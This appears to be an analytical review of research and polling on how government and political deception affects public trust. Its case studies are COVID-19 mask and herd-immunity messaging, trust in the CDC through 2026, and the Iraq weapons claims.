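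Partisan trustworthiness resembles benevolence-based trust limited to one's own group. In the coin games, people entrusted money to someone who had lied to help others but were reluctant to rely on his reports. Supporters may similarly trust a politician to fight for them after learning that he lies for them, while opponents see the same lies as a sign that he will work against them. Because people disagree about which policies are good for them, a lie that a politician considers good for the whole public can look benevolent to only part of it.

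Some supporters may also use a different standard of honesty. In *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy*, Huttunen and Lewandowsky (2026) ran four experiments with 1,537 people in Britain and the United States. They asked some participants to think of honesty as sincerely saying what one believes, and others to think of it as sticking to verifiable facts. Everyone then read about a fictitious politician. Those asked to think of honesty as sincerity were more tolerant of violations of democratic norms, such as dishonesty, inciting violence and expanding one's own power.

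This suggests why passionate campaigners might escape blame for false details, if their audience cares mostly about whether they are sincere. But Huttunen and Lewandowsky always described Mr Smith as matching the view that a participant had adopted, either speaking his mind or keeping to facts, so the results combine the effect of the participant's standard with that of the politician's style. Sincerity also did not fully excuse untruths, since participants were less tolerant of norm violations when Mr Smith told them, for example by using fabricated data, than when he was truthful.

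Huttunen and Lewandowsky also describe an earlier experiment in which lying politicians gained support when some group felt the political system was flawed or excluded them, but people did not tolerate the lies when the system seemed fair. An audience that already distrusts official institutions might therefore excuse a campaigner who deceives on its behalf more easily than it would excuse a health ministry.

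### Correcting politicians without costing them votes

People can accept that a politician's statement is false and still plan to vote for him. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) describes a November 2015 experiment that showed people true and false statements Donald Trump had made while campaigning, then explained which were which. According to *Does truth matter to voters?* (2018), refuting four of the false statements made participants believe them less but did not change their feelings about Trump or their intention to vote for him.

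The researchers offered two explanations. Voters may not care much whether politicians tell the truth. Or the credit Trump received for his true statements may have offset the damage from the false ones, since participants saw equal numbers of each. If so, a politician whose statements were mostly false should lose more support.

*Would I lie to you?* (2023) reports two British experiments in which varying the proportion of false statements had no significant effect on voting intentions. This counts against the idea that true statements offset false ones. Voting intentions did fall after participants read the statements and fact-checks, but only for politicians from the party they supported. This is the opposite of what we would expect if supporters simply excused their own side. The most likely reason is that participants already had little intention of voting for the other party's politicians.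 But because the fall did not depend on how many statements were false, it may reflect something other than disapproval of dishonesty, such as disappointment with the statements themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports a clearer test of whether people act on their disapproval. The participants were 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read that a Democratic candidate had used AI deceptively, some read that a Republican candidate had, and the rest read neither account. Democrats and Republicans agreed more strongly that their own party had violated norms after reading about its misconduct, but they rated the party no less favourably. Further tests ruled out a substantial change in these ratings.

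The study attributes this partly to loyalty and motivated reasoning. Loyalty cannot be the whole explanation, because independents did not change their ratings either. A simpler reason may be that participants learned about one candidate but rated a whole party. Most people already know a great deal about the two American parties, so one candidate's conduct adds little to what they know.

### Trust in government after good and bad news about its honesty

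Approval of a leader depends on many things besides honesty, including policies, results and party. People can also keep trusting institutions after the person in charge is disgraced. Those who despise a president may still believe the unemployment figures, and may even trust the political system more if courts or journalists expose him. By contrast, Xiang and Neo's participants kept supporting a government whose data they had begun to doubt.

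Martin, Orr and colleagues (2020), in *Political probity increases trust in government*, ran two experiments in 2014 with 643 and 1,324 Americans. Some participants read an opinion piece arguing that political corruption was rampant. Others read one arguing that corruption only seemed rampant and that most officials had good characters. Both pieces carried the byline of the same supposed law professor and former prosecutor. A control group read about two celebrities. Participants then said how much of the time they could trust the government in Washington to do what is right.

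The article about honest officials increased trust by 0.33 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. The article about corruption had almost no effect (−0.03 and −0.02). The article about honest officials had larger effects on a second measure, about 0.6 and 0.4, but that measure included statements such as "A lot of politicians are corrupt". Participants who accepted the article's argument could change their answers to these statements without becoming more willing to rely on the government.

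Good news in general did not explain the increase. In a third experiment, with 584 people, Martin and colleagues used similar articles about corruption in American football. Neither the favourable nor the unfavourable version significantly affected trust in government.

Accusations of corruption may have done no damage because trust was already so low. More than 80% of people in the control groups gave negative answers to all four items on the second measure, and about 30% gave the lowest possible rating, so they could not have recorded any further loss of trust. But a statistical correction for this gave similar results, and Martin and colleagues instead favour the explanation that evidence changes people's minds most when it contradicts what they already believe. Participants found the article about corruption more persuasive, yet those who read about honest officials were much more likely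 to say the article had changed their views.

This matches the earlier calculation about warnings, in which the first doubts did the most harm. Exposure can still harm a distrusted government. Martin and colleagues cite five field experiments in which newspaper articles about political scandals had strong and lasting effects on political trust. Those articles described particular scandals, whereas the opinion piece made a general accusation that most readers had heard many times.

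Corrections reduced support for the Chinese government by only 2.6 points in Xiang and Neo's experiment, even though public trust in it is remarkably high and the government therefore had more to lose. High trust also inclines people to believe the government when someone else contradicts it. This protection should be strongest when people have to decide whom to believe, and weaker when the proof is beyond dispute, as in Wang and Huang's experiment, where having more trust to lose should matter more.

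The public can also blame one part of the state and spare another. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey, 2025) reviews long-running American surveys in which confidence in the military rose during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, while confidence in the White House and Congress fell. Much else happened in those two decades, so the surveys cannot show how much of the change came from the false claims about Iraq's weapons. They do show that Americans judged the military separately from the politicians who ordered the wars, a difference that a single question about trust in government would have hidden.

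## Changing COVID-19 advice and public trust in health authorities

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans had to judge for themselves whether officials were lying, mistaken or changing their advice as they learned more, whereas participants in the survey experiments were told that a government or president had said something false. Critics often describe two episodes from 2020 as "noble lies": the early advice against wearing masks, and the rising estimates of how many people had to become immune before the virus would stop spreading. Anthony Fauci, who then directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, was central to both. The evidence that he misled the public is much stronger for the immunity estimates.

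### The advice against masks

On 29 February 2020, Surgeon General Jerome Adams told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. In the tweet, which 10News reproduced, he wrote that masks "are NOT effective in preventing general public from catching" the virus, but that a shortage among healthcare providers would put them and their communities at risk.

Fauci gave similar advice in an interview that CBS News' *March 2020* (2020) published on 8 March. He said there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask", because masks gave less protection than people thought and wearers tended to touch their faces. He also warned openly that buying masks could leave too few for the people who needed them.

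The CDC reversed the advice on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) advised people to cover their faces in places such as grocery stores, where they could not easily keep their distance. The agency cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. It still asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators to health workers.

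Fauci's later comments on the earlier advice sounded to some like a confession. According to PolitiFact's *Video shows outdated face mask guidance*, he told a financial news site in June that officials had called face coverings unnecessary because they feared a shortage for medical workers. A few weeks later, according to WNYC's *Fauci*, he told NPR that the mixed message had been "well meant" but "detrimental".

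Sandman (2022), a risk-communication consultant, writes in *Public Health Tells Noble Lies* that Fauci advised against masks to save them for health workers, "not because he thought it was true", and later acknowledged the lie. This is right only if Fauci believed in March that masks would usefully protect ordinary people, and his later statements don't establish that he did. They explain why officials did not want people to buy masks, but someone can want to save masks for hospitals and also doubt that they do much good in a supermarket.

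The House Oversight Committee's *Fauci Part 2 Transcript* (2024) records a discussion of an email in which Fauci told an acquaintance that a typical drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus". If he had been deceiving the public to protect supplies, he would have had little reason to tell an acquaintance the same thing. In the interview, he said he had opposed universal masking early on because masks were scarce, there was no good evidence that they worked outside hospitals, and officials had not realised how many of the people spreading the virus had no symptoms. The private email is stronger evidence of what he believed, because he gave these reasons four years later, with a reputation to defend.

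The innocent explanation is that the advice changed because the evidence and the supply of masks changed. Putterman (2022), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, says officials first advised against masks because they were unsure how the virus spread and feared a shortage, then changed their minds when it became clear that there would be no shortage and masks reduced transmission. This explanation holds only if officials really did doubt the value of masks in March and something relevant had changed by April.

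The CDC's text supports the part about evidence, since people who feel well have a reason to cover their mouths if they can spread the virus without knowing they have it. It does not support the part about supply, because the CDC was still reserving medical masks for health workers. The change was that it now recommended cloth coverings that people could make at home. That recommendation also counts against the theory that officials lied, since officials who secretly believed in masks could have recommended homemade ones in March without reducing hospital supplies.

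Even if the innocent explanation is right, Adams claimed too much. Silent spread is a reason to think that masks protect other people, but his tweet was about whether they protect the wearer. He also said that masks were "not effective", which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody had shown they were effective, as Fauci later described the evidence. By July, Fauci was saying that masks gave wearers some protection too. The email suggests that Fauci sincerely doubted the value of masks, but it doesn't show what Adams believed.

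The public record therefore fits overconfidence, combined with a motive to discourage buying, better than it fits a deliberate lie, though not everyone would agree. Harvard Kennedy School's teaching case *A "Noble Lie?"* (2025) presents both explanations for students to debate.

### The rising estimate for herd immunity

A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that an outbreak dies out. In the simplest model, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The threshold is about 67% if R0 is 3 and 80% if it is 5.

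Early in the pandemic, Fauci tended to cite the usual herd immunity estimate of 60% to 70%. By late November 2020 he was saying "70, 75 per cent", and by 15 December, 75% to 85% (Governing, *75 to 85% would have to get vaccinated to have herd immunity*, 2020). He told the *New York Times*, in an article that also appears in Deccan Herald as *How much herd immunity is enough*, that he had raised his estimate partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was finally ready to hear what he really thought.

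Opinion polls influenced when Anthony Fauci raised his public estimate of the herd immunity threshold. When polls suggested that only about half of Americans would accept a vaccine, he said 70% to 75%. When newer polls put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit", and went to 80% or 85%. By then he believed the true threshold was somewhere between 70% and 90%, but he did not want to say 90% because that might discourage people.

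Three days after the article appeared, a CNN (2020) interviewer asked him why he had not been straight with Americans from the start. He replied that the figures were estimates based on measles, which begins to spread when fewer than 90% of people are vaccinated. He reasoned that the threshold for COVID-19 should be a little lower because it was less contagious. When the interviewer asked again about the polls, he conceded there was "a bit of that", because he wanted to encourage people to get vaccinated.

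A blog post published by PLOS defends Fauci on the ground that more transmissible variants raise the herd immunity threshold, so he was neither correcting an error nor being evasive. Such variants do raise the threshold, and epidemiologists told the *Times* that the original range had almost certainly been too low. Two of them agreed that the threshold could be 85% or higher. This supports the later figures, but it doesn't show that Fauci believed the earlier ones when he gave them, and by his own account he had held back a higher estimate.

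If that account is accurate, this was mild benevolent deception. Fauci let people believe that his best estimate was lower than it was so that they would not lose hope in vaccination. Nobody knew the true threshold, and 70% to 75% was at the bottom of the range he thought possible, so he misrepresented his own opinion rather than inventing a number. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* criticises the episode on the same ground, as an attempt to persuade people when he should have informed them.

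His admission is also hard to reconcile with a later defence of officials by Lynn Goldman, a public health dean, who told Putterman there was "no way" they had purposely misled the public.

An essay on Econlib argues that once officials choose what to say for its effect on behaviour, listeners can't tell which later advice is sincere, just as they can't learn anything from the strategic source's warnings. The argument is logically sound, but surveys would be needed to show whether many people reasoned this way about Fauci.

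### Trust in scientists and the CDC from 2020 to 2026

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. APS News (2024) reports that the share with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% in 2024. The share was 77% in the survey published by Pew Research Center (2026).

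Republicans account for most of the lasting loss. In the latest survey, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence. This gap has stayed about the same since 2021, and Republican confidence remains far below its level at the start of the pandemic.

These totals don't show that many people also moved from strong to moderate trust. Putterman cites Pew figures showing that the share with "a great deal" of confidence in medical scientists fell from 40% in November 2020 to 29% in a survey published in February 2022. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that for 50 years more than 80% of Americans have had at least some confidence in the scientific community, but the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022.

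Trust in the CDC has fallen further, and recently it has fallen most among Democrats. KFF, a health research organisation, has polled Americans about the agency since the pandemic began. Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust* gives KFF's figures for March 2020 and April 2025, and KFF (2026) gives those for January 2026. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* provides a second series, on trust in the CDC's health recommendations.

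| Poll | Date | Democrats who trust the CDC | Republicans who trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | March 2020 | about 85% | about 85% |
| KFF (vaccine information) | April 2025 | 70% | 51% |
| KFF (vaccine information) | January 2026 | 55% | 43% |
| Harvard (health recommendations) | 2025 | 92% | 63% |
| Harvard (health recommendations) | 2026 | 34% | 67% |

The two series use different questions, and KFF warns that its wording has changed over time, so small differences between rows mean little. The polls show opposite changes in Republicans' trust in the last year, but both show a large fall in Democrats' trust.

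That decline in trust followed changes at the CDC under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*, the CDC reduced the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. Trust shifted in opposite directions among Democrats and Republicans, which KFF suggested in 2025 might reflect their views of the Trump administration's overhaul of health agencies.

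The share of Americans who trusted the CDC fell from 85% in March 2020 to 47% in January 2026, but this drop should not simply be blamed on what officials said about masks or herd immunity. More than 10 points of it came after the second Trump administration began. In September 2023, well after both episodes, 88% of Democrats still trusted the agency's vaccine information.

### The reasons people give for distrust

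Some surveys measure public suspicion of health agencies and scientists. In a 2025 KFF poll described in CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls*, 32% of respondents were confident that agencies such as the CDC would act without outside pressure. In the same poll, 73% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said the agencies paid too little attention to science in vaccine decisions. Putterman cites a 2021 study by sociologists at the University of New Hampshire in which 31% of Americans said scientists adjust their findings to get the answers they want, and another 16% were unsure.

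These answers show that suspicion of political influence and dishonesty is common, but not what caused it. Someone who thinks scientists adjust their findings may have heard Fauci talk about nudging his estimate, or may have thought so for decades. A Democrat and a Republican who both doubt the CDC's independence in 2025 may have different administrations in mind.

Vaccine-hesitant people in the German survey, carried out between December 2022 and February 2023, were asked more directly about official communication. Of these respondents, 35% said this communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines, 53% said it had not changed their attitude, and 12% said it had made them more open-minded. The table compares the three groups.

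| What participants said about official communication | More sceptical (265 people) | No change (408) | More open-minded (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was incomprehensible | 91% | 77% | 26% |
| Information was missing | 61% | 36% | 37% |

People who found the communication incomprehensible then chose their three main reasons from a list and ranked them. Among those who had become more sceptical, 37% gave as their top reason that the claims of politicians and scientists had not matched reality. For another 35%, the top reason was that they saw more and more vaccinated people getting infected, even though officials had said the vaccine was 90% effective. Both complaints could describe either a lie or an honest forecast that failed. The second partly reflects the arrival of the Omicron variant, which infected many vaccinated people.

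These rankings cover what made the communication hard to understand, not which statements changed anyone's view of vaccines. People whose attitude had not changed gave almost the same answers, with 32% and 31% putting the same two reasons first. If a failed claim had turned people against vaccines, those people should complain about it noticeably more often than people whose attitude stayed the same.

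Participants did not always choose the kind of message they said they wanted. Among those who felt information was missing, 42% ranked detailed figures on side effects first, more than any other item. Yet when all participants chose the most trustworthy of four messages about the vaccine, 29% picked one that gave only its 90% effectiveness and 28% picked one that gave full figures for benefits and harms. About a third of the people who most wanted figures on side effects chose the message that did not mention harms. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed trustworthy because it was familiar.

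People may also sincerely blame officials for doubts that began with friends or a favourite politician, and choosing from a list of ready-made reasons makes this easier. The study had no measure of participants' attitudes before the pandemic, so even the reported change in attitude relies on their memory.

### Whether the episodes caused the decline

Sandman asserts that the mask advice significantly reduced public trust, but gives no data. He also argues, contrary to the usual account of misinformation, that people first lose trust in health officials and then turn to conspiracy theorists. That is plausible, but the decline in trust would look the same whichever came first.

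The timing of the decline gives the claim only weak support. Pew's 87% figure comes from the month the CDC reversed its mask advice, so the decline Pew recorded came later. Strong confidence in medical scientists fell 11 points between November 2020 and early 2022. The herd-immunity admission came during that period, but so did a change of president, the vaccination campaign, mandates and two new waves of the virus.

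Fauci still had influence after the mask reversal. Taylor, DeLeo and colleagues surveyed the same people in six states three times between May and October 2020. Those who trusted him were more likely to wear masks, and the link was especially strong among conservatives. Cautious people may have been more inclined both to trust him and to wear a mask. The survey also began too late to show whether the reversal had already reduced trust in him. His influence declined as the pandemic went on, and the researchers connect this with the growing number of other voices in the debate.

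According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials fell about as much as confidence in scientists between 2020 and 2023. None of these groups, as a profession, had advised against wearing masks and then reversed that advice, so a general loss of faith in institutions could explain much of the fall for scientists. But each group had its own troubles in those years, so the similar falls may have had different causes.

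The difference between the parties is harder to explain by deception alone. Democrats and Republicans lived through the same reversal and could read the same admission, but Democrats' confidence in scientists stayed high. Part of the explanation predates the pandemic. Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, find that Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did fifty years ago but now trust them less.

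Politicians also gave the two sides different accounts of what Fauci had done. A report by Democratic staff of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) quotes him saying that death threats against him and his wife surged whenever Senator Rand Paul accused him of being responsible for millions of deaths. He also said that scientists who wanted to defend him had told him they were too frightened, which would have left the public hearing more from his accusers. The report comes from his political allies and has no data on trust, but it shows that people had other reasons to call him a liar. Paul's main charge was that Fauci had lied to Congress about whether his agency funded research in Wuhan that made viruses more dangerous. The Democratic staff concluded that he had not, and that the dispute came largely from different definitions of such research.

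People could also lose trust without thinking anyone had lied. Mandates and school closures placed heavy burdens on families, and parents could resent them while believing that officials were sincere. In his House interview, Fauci said he knew of no analysis that weighed the harms of masking children against the protection it gave them. The narrative review *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* (De Maria, Branda and colleagues, 2026) lists changing recommendations, mandates, public disagreements between experts and political polarisation among the sources of distrust, but it doesn't separate their effects.

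A precise division may not exist, because the causes could have strengthened one another. Suppose partisan attacks alone would have lowered Republicans' trust by 10 points and the two episodes alone by 2, but together they lowered it by 18 because the episodes made the attacks more convincing. Removing the episodes would then have prevented 8 points of the loss and removing the attacks would have prevented 16, which add up to more than the 18 points lost. The experiments on partisan leniency make this kind of combination plausible, since people judged falsehoods more harshly when they came from the other side. Many Republicans may have seen Fauci as belonging to the other side by the time of his admission.

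The best estimate is that the mask reversal and the herd-immunity admission contributed somewhat to the loss of trust, mainly among people who were already suspicious because of politics, and that they explain only a minor part of the national decline. This is a low-confidence estimate because none of these surveys compares people who had heard about either episode with otherwise similar people who had not.

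A pollster who was interviewing Americans in late December 2020 could come closer by comparing answers given just before the *Times* article with answers given just after it. But this would capture only the first reaction, and accusations of deception can spread for months and change as they spread. For example, in May 2020, Facebook pages were still sharing Fauci's March interview about masks without its date, as though it were his current advice.

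## The Iraq weapons claims and later trust in government

Pollsters tracked opinion on the Iraq war for twenty years and often asked people directly whether their leaders had deceived them. The answers show how many people believed they had been deceived, and for how long. It is harder to establish how that belief affected trust, because the long and deadly war that followed the false claims may also have reduced it.

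### What the governments claimed and what investigators found

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. In its foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair said he believed that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons and still trying to develop nuclear ones. The dossier also included a report that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. President George W. Bush's administration argued that Iraq had such weapons and close ties to al-Qaida. Later investigations found no factual basis for either claim, according to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public Support for War in Iraq*.

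After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had lost most of its capability in 1991, although Saddam had wanted to be able to rebuild it.

Lord Butler reviewed the British intelligence in 2004. In a statement reproduced in Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), he said his committee had found no evidence of deliberate distortion. However, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, had warned that its information was limited, and the dossier left out those warnings. Butler also said the Joint Intelligence Committee should not have included the 45-minute claim in the form it did.

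The Iraq Inquiry criticised the government more severely in 2016. Its chairman, Chilcot (2016), said in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* that ministers had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". The inquiry found that the intelligence had not established the claims in Blair's foreword beyond doubt, and that neither the intelligence committee nor policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons. But it did not question that Blair believed what he said, and it found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

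### A sincere belief and an overstated case

Blair and his officials seem to have been wrong rather than dishonest about whether the weapons existed. Many informed people made the same mistake. The Conversation reports that Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq, told the inquiry that in 2003 he too had felt that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. British ministers also kept expecting a significant find well into 2003, which they would have had no reason to do if they had known there were no weapons.

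The British government was less straightforward about the evidence. In March 2002, Foreign Secretary Jack Straw commented that a draft paper on several countries' weapons had to show why Iraq was an exceptional threat, and "does not quite do this yet". Two weeks later, advisers told him that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat, and the government postponed publication. When it did publish a dossier that September, Blair's office wanted the wording to make the strongest possible case, according to *How the Iraq War led to a legacy of public mistrust in intelligence* (Gaskarth, 2020).

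Readers who accepted that intelligence had settled the matter "beyond doubt" therefore believed the government knew more than it did. Whether this was deception depends on whether Blair knew the evidence was weaker than he said. The Iraq Inquiry did not find that he knew this, and it blamed the intelligence committee for not making it clear to him. But it also described the foreword's wording as a deliberate choice to rely on Blair's beliefs rather than the committee's conclusions.

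Blair's motive was at least partly public-spirited. He regarded Saddam as a threat and thought that standing by the United States served Britain's long-term interests, though he also stood to gain personally from winning the argument for a policy he had committed to. The British case is best described as an honest error about the weapons combined with spin about the evidence. It was benevolent deception only to the extent that Blair or his officials knew they were making people more certain than the evidence justified.

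### British opinion from the dossier to 2023

The dossier changed few minds when it appeared. Ipsos' *Trusting The Politicians* describes a poll in which 16% of Britons said they had become more favourable to military action over the previous week and 12% less favourable. Although 54% agreed that the dossier had convinced them Iraq was a threat to peace, only 30% said it had persuaded them that military action was necessary. Butler recalled that people at first found the document "cautious, even dull", and that it attracted attention mainly after troops failed to find the weapons. By then, according to the Iraq Inquiry, it had become a standard for judging the government's good faith. The overstatement seems to have won the government little public support and later considerably damaged its credibility.

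The start of the fighting had a much larger effect. Stanyer (2004), in *Politics and the Media*, cites ICM polls in which support for military action rose from 38% just before the invasion to 54% once it was under way. Nobody had found any weapons in the meantime, so support most likely rose because people rallied behind the troops.

By June 2003, weeks after the main fighting had ended, 58% of the 1,003 adults in a Populus poll reported by Dawn thought the British and US governments had consciously exaggerated the evidence on Iraq's weapons. In the same poll, 58% still thought military action had been justified. The two figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of respondents must have held both views. For these people, believing that the evidence had been exaggerated did not discredit the decision to go to war.

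In a YouGov poll that month, a smaller share, 43%, said Blair himself had deliberately distorted information about the weapons. The table compares this result with later polls from YouGov's report on the war's tenth anniversary and its *One in five Britons believe Tony Blair should be tried as a war criminal*. The polls' wording varied slightly, and the last column excludes people who gave no view.

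| Date | Blair misled the public | He did not | No view | Misled, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 43% | 46% | 11% | 48% |
| October 2004 | 48% | 30% | 22% | 62% |
| January 2010 | 52% | 32% | 16% | 62% |
| 2013 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 62% |
| 2023 | 42% | 25% | 33% | 63% |

Among people who had a view, the share who thought Blair had misled the public hardly changed in nineteen years. The share of all people who thought so fell after 2010 because more of them had no view, perhaps because they were too young to remember the events.

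Official findings of good faith did not reverse this belief. In January 2004 Lord Hutton, a judge, reported on the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had been the source for a BBC report that Blair's office had "sexed up" the dossier. Hutton cleared the government of the main charges, and six months later Butler found no deliberate distortion. Yet by October 2004 people were more inclined to think Blair had lied than before either report. *More Spinn'd Against than Spinning?* (Strong, 2012) notes that parts of the press called Hutton's report a "whitewash", and that the public was ill-prepared to accept a verdict against the BBC. In July 2003, Ipsos' *Trust In Blair And The BBC* (2003) had found that 59% considered the BBC trustworthy, compared with 14% for Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director.

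The Iraq Inquiry accepted that Blair was sincere, but this did not noticeably soften public opinion either. A year after the inquiry reported, 33% of Britons said he had knowingly misled the country and should be tried as a war criminal, according to The Independent. The figure had been 22% in 2013 and was 21% in 2023, so renewed publicity may have hardened opinion for a while.

### American opinion on being misled

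Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether the Bush administration had "deliberately misled" them about Iraq's weapons. According to Gallup, 31% said yes in late spring 2003 and 39% in July. Editor & Publisher reported 43% for early 2004 and 47% for that October. The share reached 50% in April 2005 and 53% in October 2005, and was still 53% in 2008.

The rise came mainly from people who already opposed the president. Carroll reports in *Public Doubts "Smarts" of U.S. Intelligence Community* that about half of Democrats initially thought the administration had misled them, and 82% did by April 2005. Among Republicans, the share stayed between 8% and 15%. Most Republicans therefore never saw the missing weapons as exposing a deception, even though they knew what critics were saying.

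People also came to think the deception was more serious. Gallup asked those who felt misled how much the administration had overstated the threat. Between spring 2003 and October 2005, the share of all Americans who thought it had greatly overstated the threat to justify a war rose from 21% to 41%. The share who felt misled but thought the description of the threat was generally accurate barely changed, from 10% to 12%.

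When pollsters offered both options, more Americans said the government had stretched the truth about Iraq's weapons than said it had knowingly presented false evidence. PIPA's *U.S. Public Believes Bush Administration Stretched Truth on Iraq's WMD* (2003), published on 1 July, found that 52% thought the government had stretched the truth without making false statements. Another 10% thought it had presented evidence it knew to be false, and 32% thought it had been fully truthful.

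Some Americans never learned, or never accepted, that the claims were false. According to Gallup's *Americans Still Think Iraq Had Weapons of Mass Destruction Before War*, this partly explains why so few felt misled in 2003. *Harris poll undermines media's excuses for ignoring new evidence of Bush falsehoods* (Kalven, 2006) reports that the share who thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the US invaded rose from 36% in February 2005 to 50% in July 2006. National averages therefore understate how much trust the government lost among people who thought its claims were false, because the averages also include people who thought the claims were true.

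### Trust in Blair, in government and in intelligence

Blair's reputation suffered most clearly. In the Populus poll of June 2003, 34% said the controversy had made them less likely to trust him on other issues. In July, 41% told Ipsos he was trustworthy and 49% said he was not. Midway through Hutton's inquiry, 58% said they trusted him less than before it began, although people who had never trusted him could easily have given the same answer.

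Estimates of the damage depend heavily on the starting point. Blair's ratings rose during the invasion, so a comparison with April 2003 makes the later fall look steep. But when Ipsos asked about his handling of Iraq, disapproval exceeded approval by 24 points just before the war and by 23 points in late July. These figures measure approval rather than trust, but they suggest that part of the apparent loss was the end of a wartime boost.

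Labour won the 2005 election even though most likely voters distrusted Blair. Strong cites a poll before the election in which 57% of likely voters called him untrustworthy, but 30% thought he would make the best prime minister, more than chose either of his rivals. Labour's majority in Parliament fell from 167 seats to 66. An analysis for the party estimated that about 4% of all voters switched from Labour to the Liberal Democrats late in the campaign because of Iraq, after journalists obtained the government's full legal advice on the war.

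It is harder to show that trust in government as a whole fell because of Iraq. In February 2002, before the dossier existed, only 20% of Britons trusted ministers to tell the truth. The figure had not risen above 23% in any Ipsos survey since 1983, so it had little room to fall further. Confidence in Blair's government had also been declining for other reasons. In Gallup polls, the share who thought it had been honest and trustworthy fell from 56% in January 1998 to 36% in September 2000. Stanyer concludes that the events of 2003 reinforced a growing distrust of government communication. This is plausible, but most of the polls he cites are about Blair and the war.

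Intelligence agencies may have lost trust even among people who did not think anyone had lied. In April 2005, just after a presidential commission had called the agencies' prewar judgements on Iraq's weapons "dead wrong", Gallup found that 52% of Americans were not confident that the agencies were giving the administration accurate information about threats from places such as Iran and North Korea. Carroll gives no prewar figure for comparison. About 40% of Republicans lacked confidence in the agencies, but only 14% thought the administration had misled the public. At least a quarter of Republicans must therefore have doubted the agencies' information without believing that the administration had misled the public.

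A reputation for error can damage the credibility of a government's next warning as much as a reputation for deceit can. This fits the experiments in which Americans punished presidents as severely for mistakes as for deliberate misinformation. Iraq is therefore a poor guide to the effect of deception alone, because the same events exposed both error and deceit.

### Syria, Salisbury and Ukraine

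In 2013 Parliament rejected the government's plan for military action in Syria, the first such defeat since the 1780s. Ministers had again relied on intelligence, and Gaskarth writes that they met far greater scepticism, with Iraq as a key reference point. But Iraq also gave politicians a reason to vote no even if they believed the new intelligence, because they could expect another intervention to go badly.

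British opinion that year supported both reasons. In YouGov's tenth-anniversary poll, 50% thought Blair had deliberately misled them about Iraq's weapons, 56% thought the war had increased the risk of terrorism in Britain, and 71% expected Iraq to remain unstable. A voter who fully trusted the intelligence services could have opposed action in Syria on the last two grounds alone. Party interest also affects any parliamentary vote, because an opposition can gain from defeating a government whatever it thinks of the evidence. To separate disbelief from war-weariness, a pollster would have to ask people whether they accepted the intelligence, and then ask those who did whether they favoured military action.

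The poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former double agent, in Salisbury in 2018 is a better test of disbelief, because accepting that Russia was responsible did not commit Britain to an invasion. A Labour spokesperson responded to the government's accusation by calling the history of "WMD and intelligence" "problematic to put it mildly". Labour had made the Iraq claims itself, but it was now in opposition under different leaders, who had less reason to defend Blair and some reason to question a Conservative government. The remark shows that the Iraq claims were still being used as an argument fifteen years later, but not how many members of the public found the argument convincing.

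By then the government had made the intelligence committee more independent, and the Secret Intelligence Service had made a senior officer responsible for the accuracy of its reports. Gaskarth still expected it to be some time before people would take a government's word when it presented intelligence as proof. Outsiders can't easily see reforms of this kind, so warnings may become more reliable long before the public trusts them more.

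In late 2021 Britain and the United States warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but several allied governments remained unconvinced until it did. Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) says this was because the allies' own analysts expected Russia to stop short of an invasion, and because the allies were unwilling to take British and American statements on faith. Only the second reason could be a legacy of Iraq. The doubts also came from governments with their own intelligence services, so they are not evidence about public trust.

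Chatham House suggests that the accuracy of the warnings, and the two governments' openness in sharing them, "may well have restored faith" in their intelligence. Accuracy alone should help less than one might expect. In the earlier calculation about honest and strategic sources, a correct warning slightly lowers a listener's confidence that a source is honest, from 30% to 28%. This is because an honest source sometimes misses a danger, while a strategic source never does because it always warns.

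However, real warnings contain more detail than a yes or no. Someone who only wanted to alarm people would be unlikely to guess the details of a military build-up correctly, and outsiders could check much of what the two governments said against satellite images. Making detailed claims that others can verify is therefore a more promising way to regain trust than being right about the danger in general.

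### Separating the deception from the war

By July 2009 the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis and displaced more than a million, according to Chilcot. MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) puts the military deaths at 179 British and almost 4,500 American. Chilcot also called the planning for the aftermath "wholly inadequate". People could turn against a leader for any of these reasons, even if he had described the evidence accurately. National polls can't separate these effects from the effect of the false claims, because no similar public experienced only the war or only the claims.

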